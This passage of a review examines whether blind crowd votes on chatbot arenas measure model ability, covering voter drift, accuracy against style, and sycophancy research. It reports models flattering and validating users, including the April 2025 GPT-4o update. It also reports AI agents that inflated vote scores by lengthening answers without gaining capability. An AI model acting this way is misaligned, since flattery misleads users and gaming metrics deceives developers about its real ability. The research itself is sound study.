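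These identifiers come from network addresses, so they don't reliably identify individual people. A university or household may share one address, and the people voting from it can change. Someone who switches networks will look like a newcomer. The comparison also can't separate stricter voters from harder prompts, because a person who learns more about chatbots may both ask harder questions and judge the answers more strictly.

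Arena chooses which models a visitor sees, so the researchers could run a test that was closer to an experiment. They found that people didn't judge more harshly just after seeing a strong model. If experience with better AI does raise people's standards, it probably does so gradually. But the log doesn't record which other chatbots voters had used, and the quality of Arena's models rose almost in a straight line with time. The researchers therefore can't use the votes to separate the effect of better models from that of anything else that increased over the same months.

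A direct test would show people the same saved answers at intervals, so that neither the prompts nor the models' settings could change. It could also establish whether standards have kept rising since August 2024, when the data end.

### Using frozen models as a reference

Arena can correct for much of the drift without knowing its cause. For each of 18 frozen models with many votes, Chen, Zheng and Zhu used pairs that didn't include that model to estimate the monthly rise in rejections, then subtracted it from the model's own results. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 seemed to be getting significantly worse, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. Afterwards the average was 0.19 points, though rejections still rose significantly for three models and fell significantly for one.

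The correction works because the drift was largely the same for all the models. Harder prompts would also affect all of them, so the correction's success isn't evidence that voters became stricter. The correction also removes any real rise in what people need from a chatbot. Chen, Zheng and Zhu therefore recommend publishing both the original and corrected figures.

### When people say a model has got worse

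The same method could help check complaints about a current chatbot. Suppose rejections of its answers rise by 10 points over six months, while rejections of frozen models in blind votes on similar prompts rise by 8. Only 2 points would then need an explanation specific to that chatbot.

Most complaints don't include such a comparison. Walker (2026), in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*, reported a poll in which more than 60% of over 1,200 Android Authority readers thought Gemini had got worse in recent months. The readers chose whether to take part, knew which product they were judging and had no fixed version to compare it with. Their answers are evidence of dissatisfaction, but not of whether Gemini changed.

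Rising expectations don't make such complaints wrong, though, and Claude users had good reason to complain in the spring of 2026. On 14 April, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported that some of the company's heaviest users thought Claude's performance had declined. Later that month, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirmed three causes in Claude Code, its programming tool, and two related products:

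- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium, because long waits made the program seem frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that affected sessions left idle for more than an hour. Claude then kept losing its earlier reasoning on every turn, which made it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
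- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short. One later evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

The names Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 stayed the same throughout. At first, Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems. Blind votes could have missed them too, because the changes didn't affect Anthropic's API, and a platform that used the API would have shown voters answers without these faults.

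## Accuracy against style in individual votes, and agreement with benchmarks

Votes would be an uncertain guide to models' ability even if voters' standards never drifted. A voter may choose an answer because it is correct or because it looks good. Researchers have tried to tell these reasons apart by checking whether the more accurate answer won individual votes and by comparing whole rankings with benchmarks.

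### What a mistake costs in votes

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analyzed 128,317 English-language battles among 105 models, from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025. They had the language model GLM 5.2 score every answer from 0 to 10 for factual accuracy and told it to ignore style, length and helpfulness. A 10 means every checkable claim is right and any code would run, a 6 or 7 allows a minor error, and a 0 or 1 means the answer is fundamentally wrong or made up. One answer got a 0 for claiming to have watched a YouTube video and inventing the moment when a player came up to bat.

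GLM gave both answers the same accuracy score in nearly 40% of the battles with a winner or a tie, so accuracy as GLM measured it can't have decided those votes. In the rest, the answer with the higher score won 58% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. The share rose to 64% when the two scores fell in different bands (0–3, 4–6 and 7–10).

These raw shares mix accuracy with everything else that differs between two answers. To separate them, Fradkin and colleagues fitted a choice model, which works like the Bradley–Terry formula but gives a value to each answer as well as to each model. In simplified form, the value V of an answer to a voter is:

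$$V = \delta_{\text{model}} + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_{13} x_{13} - w\,L(s)$$

Here δ is the model's lasting appeal, and the x's are 13 features of the answer, such as its length, tables and emojis. The accuracy score is s, and L(s) is the value an answer loses by scoring s instead of 10. The weight w is how much this voter cares about accuracy, and it averages 1. If the voter doesn't reject both answers, the log-odds of choosing A over B equal A's value minus B's.

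An answer that scores 7 loses 0.29, and one that scores 3 loses 1.3. If the two are otherwise equal, the difference of 1.01 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of winning. The last column of the table converts the other losses in the same way, for an average voter and prompt.

| Score | Share of answers | Loss compared with a 10 | How often a 10 beats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 16% | 0.13 | 53% |
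| 7 | 4% | 0.29 | 57% |
| 5 | 3% | 0.50 | 62% |
| 4 | 9% | 0.76 | 68% |
| 3 | 3% | 1.3 | 79% |
| 2 | 7% | 1.9 | 87% |
| 1 | 4% | 2.9 | 95% |

Fradkin and colleagues found that accuracy affected votes more than any other feature of an answer, but most of the effect came from answers that were badly wrong. A perfect answer beat one with a minor error only 57% of the time, and only about 54% of the time on prompts where long, heavily formatted answers tend to win.

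An answer one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time, about as often as a perfect answer beats one that scores 6. But one standard deviation is a big difference in length, roughly triple the number of tokens, judging by the spread of lengths in the data. GLM's scores also didn't measure completeness, so an answer with twice as many correct facts as another could get the same score. Longer answers therefore probably win partly because they contain more substance.

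About 65% of the answers already scored 8 or more, and the models that wrote them are now a year or more old. If today's leading models make fewer gross errors, more of their battles will fall in the top rows of the table, where accuracy hardly affects the result. Votes would then be a poorer measure of accuracy among the best models than among the weak ones.

### How far to trust a machine fact-checker

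These results depend on GLM's scores. Fradkin and colleagues checked those scores against a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, not against human fact-checkers. In a sample of 1,400 battles, the two judges put 81% of answers in the same band. They agreed least about the middle band. Of the answers GLM scored 4 to 6, Opus put only 46% in that band, 37% higher and 17% lower. The judges also disagreed more often when the prompt or the answer was very long. When both judges found a difference between the two answers in a battle, they agreed 84% of the time on which was more accurate.

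Random scoring errors make voters seem to choose the more accurate answer less often than they do. Suppose voters choose it 70% of the time, and the judge, GLM, identifies it 84% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, voters will seem to choose it only 64% of the time. But some of their mistakes are probably related. GLM and a voter could both accept the same fluent falsehood, and the scores would then make voters look better at spotting errors than they are. Because language models can share mistakes like this, their agreement is weaker evidence than a check by people who looked up the facts.

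Judge error also affects the estimate that 16% of users give accuracy no weight, because a voter who rightly ignores a wrong score looks like one who ignores accuracy. The estimate depends on assuming that no voter prefers less accurate answers, so w can be zero but not negative. Without that assumption, the formula fits the votes equally well, and 10% of users come out as mildly preferring the less accurate answer.

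A version with three groups of users predicted new votes slightly better than either. In that version, 35% of users give accuracy almost no weight, 48% give it about a fifth of the average weight, and 17% give it more than five times the average. The last group would account for about 90% of all the weight on accuracy. The votes aren't enough to determine which version is right. The fit also treats each battle as if it came from a different person, so "16% of users" could equally mean that everyone ignores accuracy about one time in six.

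### One ranking for people who disagree

Voters differ even more about style. For the average voter, an answer with a table wins 54% of the time against an otherwise identical answer without one. But an estimated 42% of users prefer the version without the table, and 46% dislike emojis. Users disagree less about length, and only 9% prefer shorter answers.

Fradkin and colleagues simulated how these differences affect the choice of a model. They collected answers from ten models to 4,916 prompts and simulated users with tastes drawn from the estimated distribution. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average appeal, but it was the best single model for only 47% of the users. Someone who knew each user's tastes and picked the most suitable of the ten finished answers would beat Gemini's answer 65% of the time. Someone who knew only the prompt would beat it 54% of the time.

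The models behind those personal choices averaged 63 points on the Intelligence Index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis, which combines seven benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70. Votes and benchmarks can therefore favour different models even when no voter makes a mistake, because people want different things. The 65% is a prediction from the fitted formula, not a count of new votes. Choosing from ten Gemini answers could also achieve about two thirds of the gain in value, because the same model's answers vary. Arena rarely links one person's votes over time, so some apparent differences between people may be changes in what one person wants.

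Pooling different tastes distorted the predicted odds in the earlier example of chatty and terse models. It can also hide who is unhappy with the ranking. Haghtalab and colleagues give an example with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of users rank the models from a (best) to f (worst), and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. In a second population, opinions are much more mixed, and half the users like a best, 30% like b best and 20% like c best. In both populations, each model beats every model later in the alphabet by 60% to 40%.

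Arena's method would therefore give both populations the same ranking, with a, b and c at the top. Those three include everyone's favourite in the second population, but in the first they are the three models that 40% of users like least.

Haghtalab and colleagues detect this with a test called local stability. A list of the top k models passes if no more than 1/k of users prefer any one outside model to every model on the list. In the first population, the top three fails because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to a, b and c.

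To try the test on Arena, they took the top 20 models in the release of about 140,000 battles and ranked them separately in each of the 20 largest prompt categories. They then simulated groups of users whose tastes clustered around these rankings. When users within a group had very similar tastes, Arena's method failed the test for the top four and the top five. With more variety it failed only for the top five, and with a lot of variety it passed in every case. When a top-five list fails, more than a fifth of users prefer the same model that was left off it. The simulated tastes were based on prompt categories, while real people ask about many things, so the result shows that the problem could arise on Arena but not how many visitors it affects.

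The alternative ranking that Haghtalab and colleagues propose passed in every simulation. It needs several votes from each user, on pairs of models chosen based on that user's earlier votes. Collecting single votes from more users wouldn't be a substitute. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a proof that when each user makes only one comparison, a model's average value to users cannot be recovered.

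The platform does record one difference between voters, which is their language. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) found that separate rankings for each language predicted Arena votes better than the global ranking did, while separate rankings for each task predicted them only a little better. The language result may reflect models' abilities as well as voters' tastes, because a model can be more capable in one language than in another.

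### From single votes to model scores

A vote between two answers is weak evidence about the two models, partly because each model's accuracy varies so much from answer to answer. In Fradkin and colleagues' data, differences between models' averages account for only 9% of the variation in accuracy scores, and the other 91% is among answers from the same model. A strong model can easily lose a vote by giving one of its worse answers.

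Averaging over thousands of battles removes much of that luck. When Fradkin and colleagues scored the 105 models from votes alone, a ten-point lead on the Intelligence Index was associated with 0.25 higher log-odds of winning, or a 56% win rate. By the same relationship, a model near the top of the sample, with an index of 63, would beat one near the bottom, with an index of 25, about 72% of the time. The index and two other model attributes together explained 58% of the variation in the vote-based scores.

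The advantage of a higher index fell from 0.25 to 0.11 once the formula included the accuracy and style of the answers. This suggests that capable models get about half of their extra votes because their answers are more accurate or better presented. The rest could come from abilities that neither measure captures, or from something else capable models share, such as more training in conversation.

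So across a wide range of models, votes and benchmarks broadly agree, as they did for the raw Compar:IA ranking. The agreement varies by benchmark and is harder to judge among similar models.

### Ten models from the same base

RSI Arena offers a closer comparison because its ten models began as copies of one NVIDIA base model. Ten AI agents trained them separately for up to six days, and Huang and colleagues then tested them on 20 benchmarks and in blind votes. To combine the benchmark results, they measured how much of the gap between the base model's score and that of NVIDIA's own assistant each model had closed. If the base model scores 20 and NVIDIA's assistant scores 60, a model that scores 50 has closed 75% of the gap. A model's "progress" is the median of these percentages over 12 of the benchmarks.

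The table gives Spearman correlations with the first round of votes, before any correction for style.

| Measure | Correlation with the votes |
|---|---|
| WildBench, chat answers graded by an AI judge | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard, chat answers graded by an AI judge | 0.85 |
| SciCode, scientific coding | 0.82 |
| Median length of the model's answers | 0.78 |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 0.77 |
| Progress over 12 benchmarks | 0.73 |
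| AIME 2026, competition mathematics | 0.10 |
| HMMT February 2026, competition mathematics | −0.30 |

With only ten models, a correlation has to be above about 0.65 or below −0.65 to be distinguishable from chance. The correlation with WildBench clearly passes this threshold, but the two with mathematics benchmarks don't. Both mathematics results are also compatible with a moderate positive correlation. For AIME, a rough 95% interval runs from −0.6 to 0.7. These results therefore give no evidence that votes follow skill at competition mathematics, but they don't rule it out. Only about 12% of visitors' questions were about mathematics, and probably few of those were olympiad problems.

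The model with the best AIME score came eighth in the votes, and voters' judgment had little to do with it. Muse Spark 1.3, the agent that trained the model, had taught it to reason at length, which helped it in the exam but hurt it in conversation. In 8.6% of its battles, the reasoning used up all the space allowed for an answer, and the site had to prompt it for a final one.

Benchmarks also have faults. GPQA requires a last line in a fixed format, and one model omitted that line from 1,504 of its 1,584 answers and scored 2.3%. That low score partly reflects a failure to follow the format, so a ranking that disagrees with it isn't necessarily wrong about the model's knowledge of science.

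The high correlation with WildBench could partly reflect a shared preference for long answers. WildBench uses an AI judge, and such judges often favour long answers, as the voters here did. Answer length alone matched the votes about as well as GPQA did. The correlation is therefore good evidence that an AI judge can predict a chat ranking, but weaker evidence that the ranking measures ability.

In the second round, after the agents had used the votes to train their models further, the correlation between benchmark progress and the style-corrected votes was 0.30, down from 0.72. The correlation for WildBench was 0.79. Ten models are too few to establish that the drop was real, but one would expect a drop if the agents had learned to please voters without making their models more capable. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and adjusted its model to write more.

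The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose far with voters as its answers grew longer, but gained only 4 percentage points in median benchmark progress. The one trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 points with voters, relative to NVIDIA's assistant, but lost 18 percentage points on the benchmarks, mostly because it stopped using the required answer formats. Across all ten models, the two kinds of change were unrelated (correlation −0.19). A developer whose model rises in the votes after an update therefore can't assume that the model has become more capable.

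### Better charts or a more correct report

Short chat answers give a voter little to check. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected votes on data analysis reports that average 13 pages and about 3,200 words. Users of the platform upload a dataset and a request, two models each carry out a full analysis, and the user votes without knowing which model wrote which report. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models.

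Users could also tick reasons for their choice. In the 1,751 votes with a reason, 61% said that the winning report was more complete, 48% that it was more accurate and 32% that it had better charts. These reasons only partly matched the features of the reports. When Sun and colleagues compared nine features at once, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of figures multiplied the odds of winning by 1.68, and the same increase in tables multiplied them by 1.58. Extra words made no clear difference. Counting figures doesn't measure correctness, so Sun and colleagues asked three AI judges to compare 500 of the pairs.

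Each judge agreed with the user about two thirds of the time. In 37 pairs, all three judges found that one report had the better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 15 of these pairs, or 40.5%, while the individual judges chose it in 68% to 78% of them.

A sample of 37 gives a 95% interval from about 26% to 57%, so the users may have been choosing evenly between the two reports. They clearly didn't favour correctness as strongly as the judges did. But the same judges had decided which report was more correct, which partly explains their high figures. No independent experts checked the 37 pairs, and the users may have seen merits or mistakes that the judges missed.

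One task, a survival analysis, shows what a user could easily overlook. Survival analysis estimates the time until an event such as a death or a machine failure, and it has to allow for incomplete data because the event usually hasn't happened yet in every case. The user chose the report with the stronger charts. All three judges chose the other, and two explained that it handled the incomplete data properly and didn't treat a non-significant difference as proof that two groups were the same. Spotting that mistake takes some training in statistics, and a person with that training has less need to ask a model for the analysis.

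### Why votes can be evidence of ability

Votes have a clear advantage over fixed tests because the questions keep changing. Once a benchmark's questions are public, they can end up in training data, and a model may then reproduce memorized answers. Chiang and colleagues designed Arena partly to avoid this. Visitors repeat some questions, but a new prompt has no answer key for a model to memorize.

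The voter also usually wrote the prompt, so they know better than any test designer what a useful answer would be. Real tasks often have several good solutions. For example, two data reports can both be sound, and a test with one correct answer can't show which helped the user more.

Arena's prompts also separate strong models from weak ones, at least on some subjects. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on game programming in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. Even a fairly careless voter would probably notice which game program worked.

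Agreement with experts is the most direct evidence that the votes are sound. In the founding paper's test, the crowd agreed with experts nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other. The experts mostly disagreed over prompts with no single right answer, where a mismatch isn't really an error. The crowd also agreed with the experts about as often as GPT-4 did, which matters because many benchmarks now use AI judges instead of people.

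Careless votes do limited harm if they are random. If one voter in five votes at random, a true win rate of 64% shows up as 61%, but with enough votes the models still rank in the right order. The ranking goes wrong only when voters make the same mistake often enough in favour of the same kind of model.

### What voters can't check

Surge AI, a company that sells data and evaluation services, has criticized Arena, saying that its voters skim for two seconds and reward length, bold type and emojis over facts. It describes a vote won by an answer that treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, although the round pan has an area of 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. Surge AI reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them.

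That figure is hard to accept as a measure of Arena. Surge AI doesn't explain how it chose the votes, who reviewed them or how it counted ties. If every case had a clear winner, 52% would mean the voters did slightly worse than chance. That is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, where the crowd agreed with experts, and with Fradkin and colleagues' data, where accurate answers won more often. Surge AI also gives no evidence for the two seconds.

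RSI Arena did check whether its voters had time to read. Huang and colleagues discarded 394 of the 1,685 first-round votes because the voter had not had enough time or the vote looked unreliable. They also slipped in battles where one answer was off-topic, and voters chose correctly in 100 of 102. So most voters there were paying attention, but an off-topic answer is far easier to notice than a false date.

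People also seem to vote readily when there is little to judge. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, examined 135,634 Arena votes and found more than 1,000 prompts that were only greetings, such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner in 79% of these battles, compared with about 73% overall. Some may have preferred the friendlier reply, but replies to a greeting don't show which model knows more. Greetings make up less than 1% of the prompts, so they can't distort the ranking much by themselves.

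The mix of subjects has a larger effect. Jung and colleagues found that about 30% of the prompts were about programming and software, and that the order of the models changed from topic to topic. The programming prompts could make the overall ranking a better guide to ability in one respect, because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. But they also make the ranking reflect the needs of programmers more than those of lawyers or nurses.

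The most serious difficulty is that people often ask a question because they don't know the answer, which makes them poor judges of whether a confident reply is true. Few visitors are likely to check facts as carefully as the founding paper's experts did, and even those experts were students, not specialists in the subject of each prompt. Their agreement with the crowd is reassuring for questions that an educated person can look up, but not for a proof, a diagnosis or a legal argument that only a specialist could fault.

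LMArena says it aims for truthful and scientific evaluation "grounded in real-world uses", and it has acted on some of these complaints with style control and a filter for arbitrary voting. The filter partly addresses Surge AI's charge that Arena has no quality control. But neither measure can correct for a plausible falsehood that most voters believe, because sincere votes for a wrong answer look like any other votes in the data. Voters may be especially easy to convince when the wrong answer repeats what they already thought.

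## Do voters reward sycophancy?

Sycophancy means agreeing with or validating a user when the facts or the situation call for correction. A common explanation is that people prefer answers that agree with them, so models trained on human feedback learn to flatter. Votes can help test whether people have this preference, but testing whether it makes models sycophantic requires evidence from training.

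### The case against human feedback

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a logistic regression estimated how well each feature predicted the crowdworkers' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also helped an answer to win, and no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

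Crowdworkers also compared two answers to users who stated one of 266 misconceptions. One answer agreed persuasively, and the other corrected the mistake and explained why it was wrong. The crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions, the ones that Claude 2 rated as more likely to be true. Flattery might work better on Arena's visitors, because they judge replies to their own messages, while the crowdworkers judged replies to someone else's mistake.

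Some kinds of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with a reward model based partly on human choices. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another Claude model, two kinds of sycophancy decreased. Claude 2 was sycophantic before this stage of its training began, so they thought earlier stages had probably contributed.

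### Separating warranted from unwarranted agreement

The regression on HH-RLHF counted agreement with any belief, true or false. If a user says that the Earth orbits the Sun, an answer that agrees is simply correct. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, therefore built a grader that takes the user's claim into account. The grader is a language model, and it works as follows:

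1. It finds the claims in the user's message and labels the validity of each. A claim can be valid, partially valid, contested, unsupported or invalid. Two further labels cover religious or value-based claims and personal experiences that nobody else can check.
2. It scores how the answer responds to each claim, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. Clarifying questions and neutral replies fall in between.
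3. It combines the two. An answer that fails to challenge a claim in need of correction counts as inappropriate agreement, and one that strongly challenges a valid claim counts as inappropriate pushback.

An answer can validate a claim without explicitly agreeing with it. In one of the study's examples, a user has read that vaccines cause autism and asks for the mechanism. An answer that mentions "various theories" and calls the science "still debated" counts as implicit validation because it treats a settled question as open.

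Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied the grader to samples from Arena, HH-RLHF and a third dataset, Community Alignment, keeping only conversations where the user made at least one claim. That left 12,759 examples from Arena. The last column of the table leaves out pairs whose answers were equally agreeable.

| Data | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | More agreeable answer wins, ties left out |
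|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points | 59% |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points | 52% |

The gap is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable. Sampling error is about one point with this many Arena pairs, so the more agreeable answer clearly won more often. But in just over half of them, the two answers were equally agreeable, so something else must have decided those votes.

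### What the Arena average hides

The 8.6-point gap is an average that covers agreement of any kind. Someone who cared only about the truth would also prefer agreement when the user was right, but disagreement when the user was wrong. The next table separates some of these cases and gives each gap in percentage points.

| User's claim | Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
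| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +11.5 | +15.1 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +7.8 | +9.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

The 14.2-point gap for valid factual claims is not concerning, because agreeing was accurate. The 23.4-point gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims is more concerning. Agreement is least appropriate for these claims, which include one-sided accounts of a quarrel and plans to get back at someone, and a good answer would push back. This is the largest gap among the Arena results in this table, even though Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is often strongest where agreement is appropriate.

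That figure is uncertain. The study reports any group with more than 100 examples, and a group that small would have a margin of error of about 14 points, more than the difference between 23.4 and 14.2. The study also groups each conversation by its least valid claim. Arena conversations contained 2.5 claims on average, so the invalid claim may not always have been the moral one.

The less agreeable answers may also have lost for reasons other than disagreement. When someone describes a quarrel, an answer that challenges them may also lecture them or refuse to help. VibeCheck found that answers with less moralizing tended to win votes, and a voter can dislike a lecture while accepting its point. The gaps also aren't adjusted for length, accuracy or the strength of the two models, all of which affect votes.

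How users presented their claims also mattered. When they seemed defensive or wanted only validation, Arena's gap was 21.8 points for valid claims and 18.8 for contested ones. When they made an invalid claim but seemed open to criticism, the gap was −3.5 points. The less agreeable answer won slightly more often in those cases, which suggests that some voters reward correction when they are open to it.

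Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted the flagged answers directly. In about 20% of the Arena battles, only one answer contained inappropriate agreement, and it won 55% of the time. In 8.5%, only one answer contained inappropriate pushback, and it lost 74% of the time. Voters therefore punished a model for wrongly contradicting them much more than they rewarded one for wrongly agreeing. Voters who punish wrong contradictions aren't necessarily seeking flattery, but a developer who simply trained a model to contradict people less would probably still gain votes.

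The grader makes mistakes. It matched the majority view of three human judges on 92% of 299 test answers. But when Bhattacharjee and colleagues regraded the Arena and HH-RLHF pairs with two other models, any two of the three graders gave the same verdict on which answer was more agreeable, or that neither was, only 54% to 61% of the time. Arena's overall gap was 10.2 points with one of the other graders and 9.2 with the other, so the overall gap is much more reliable than the label on any single battle.

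### Different voters and different answers

The gap nearly disappears in Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons that Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Three of the dataset's creators also worked on Bhattacharjee's study. Zhang's team had found that ordinary answers from 21 models covered only a narrow range of values, so people with other values had no suitable answer to choose. To widen the range, the team asked one model to write four answers to each prompt "that represent diverse values". Annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India then chose the one they preferred.

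Equal scores were common in this dataset, but they don't explain the small gap. Without them, the more agreeable answer still won only 52% of the time, compared with 59% on Arena. Language doesn't explain it either, since the gap was 0.7 points among English examples alone. A different mix of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was smaller than Arena's for every kind of claim in the table.

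Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the task changed how people judged. An Arena visitor compares two models' replies and picks a favourite, while an annotator who sees four answers based on different values may think harder about what a good answer should say. This explanation is plausible, but the people, prompts and answers also differed. To isolate the effect of the task, researchers would have to show the same pairs of answers to similar people under both sets of instructions.

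Community Alignment's average also hides differences between types of claims. Among annotators in the United States, the gap was +10.1 points for invalid factual claims and −14.2 points for users' contested claims about themselves. So even a dataset with almost no overall preference for agreement could reward agreement when users are wrong.

### Choosing an assistant after talking to it

Unlike existing votes, experiments can vary sycophancy on purpose. For *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 adults in the United States to describe a personal situation they wanted advice on. Each participant discussed it briefly with three assistants, labelled only as Models A, B and C. All three were GPT-4o with different instructions. One affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral, and one questioned the user's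 reasoning.

When asked which assistant they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their chosen assistant understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging assistant more often called its advice the most objective. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also found a clear preference for sycophantic advice on personal matters.

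The design resembles a blind vote, but none of the three assistants behaved like an ordinary chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues used a second model call to remove any remaining validation from the neutral assistant's replies. The result therefore doesn't show that people would choose the sycophantic assistant over ordinary GPT-4o, which already validates users to some extent.

Two other experiments did include an ordinary assistant, and making it more sycophantic didn't make it more popular. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They rated their satisfaction at 3.76 out of 5 for the version that put accuracy ahead of agreement and 4.41 for the ordinary version, which had no special instructions. Neither of the two versions instructed to be sycophantic got significantly higher ratings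 than the ordinary one.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,500 people to make a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. An ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the option a person was already leaning towards than against it. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to be even more sycophantic, people found it less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, though the evidence for that was weak.

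These results suggest that people like roughly the amount of agreement they already get from chatbots. They dislike getting much less, but don't reliably reward more. If Arena's voters are similar, a developer could gain votes by making a blunt model more agreeable, but not by making an agreeable model sycophantic. How much agreement people want may also depend on the subject, since people seeking comfort about a relationship probably want more validation than people choosing an investment.

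### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a model becoming too sycophantic involved user ratings, but not blind votes between models. OpenAI describes the case in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

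The update included several changes, among them a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably made the problem worse. Its account doesn't include separate tests of how much each change contributed.

OpenAI had also tried the update on a small number of users before the full release, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the positive results from users and released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

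A user who gives a thumbs-up is rating one answer from a product they know, sometimes in a chat that draws on memories of earlier chats, and may have no other answer to compare it with. An Arena voter, by contrast, sees two answers from unnamed models, so a flattering answer may appear next to one that points out a mistake by the user. OpenAI's trial with users was closer to Arena, because such trials can include side-by-side comparisons, but OpenAI reported only the overall impression.

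The ratings also fed directly into GPT-4o's training, whereas an Arena vote affects a model only if its developer trains on the data or uses the scores to choose between versions. The episode is therefore good evidence that popularity with users can hide sycophancy, but not that blind votes caused any.

### Where in training sycophancy appears

If human preferences were the main cause of sycophancy, sycophancy should rise sharply when developers train a model on those preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. A model first learns to predict text, then learns from examples of instructions and good responses (supervised fine-tuning), and then from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

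Yang and colleagues used three tests, which measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back, how often it agreed with the user's stated opinion, and how much it validated people who described personal problems. Higher percentages in the table mean more sycophancy.

| Test | Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
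| Abandoning correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Siding with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Validating in personal matters | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
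| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the rise in validation came during fine-tuning. OLMo 3's largest rise in siding with opinions came after preference training, in a final stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

Yang and colleagues' headline figure is that the fine-tuned models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. This slightly understates the effect of preference training, because the opinion test has two options and a neutral model would score 50%. Measured from 50%, fine-tuned Tülu 3 had 83% of the sycophancy it had after preference training, so preference training still added the smaller part.

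Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished sycophantic from non-sycophantic replies, then measured how strongly each training example produced it. Fine-tuning and preference examples scored about the same on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. In the preference data, the preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones for all three models. The preference data therefore leaned towards sycophancy, as Sharma and colleagues had found in HH-RLHF, but this had little effect on models that were already sycophantic.

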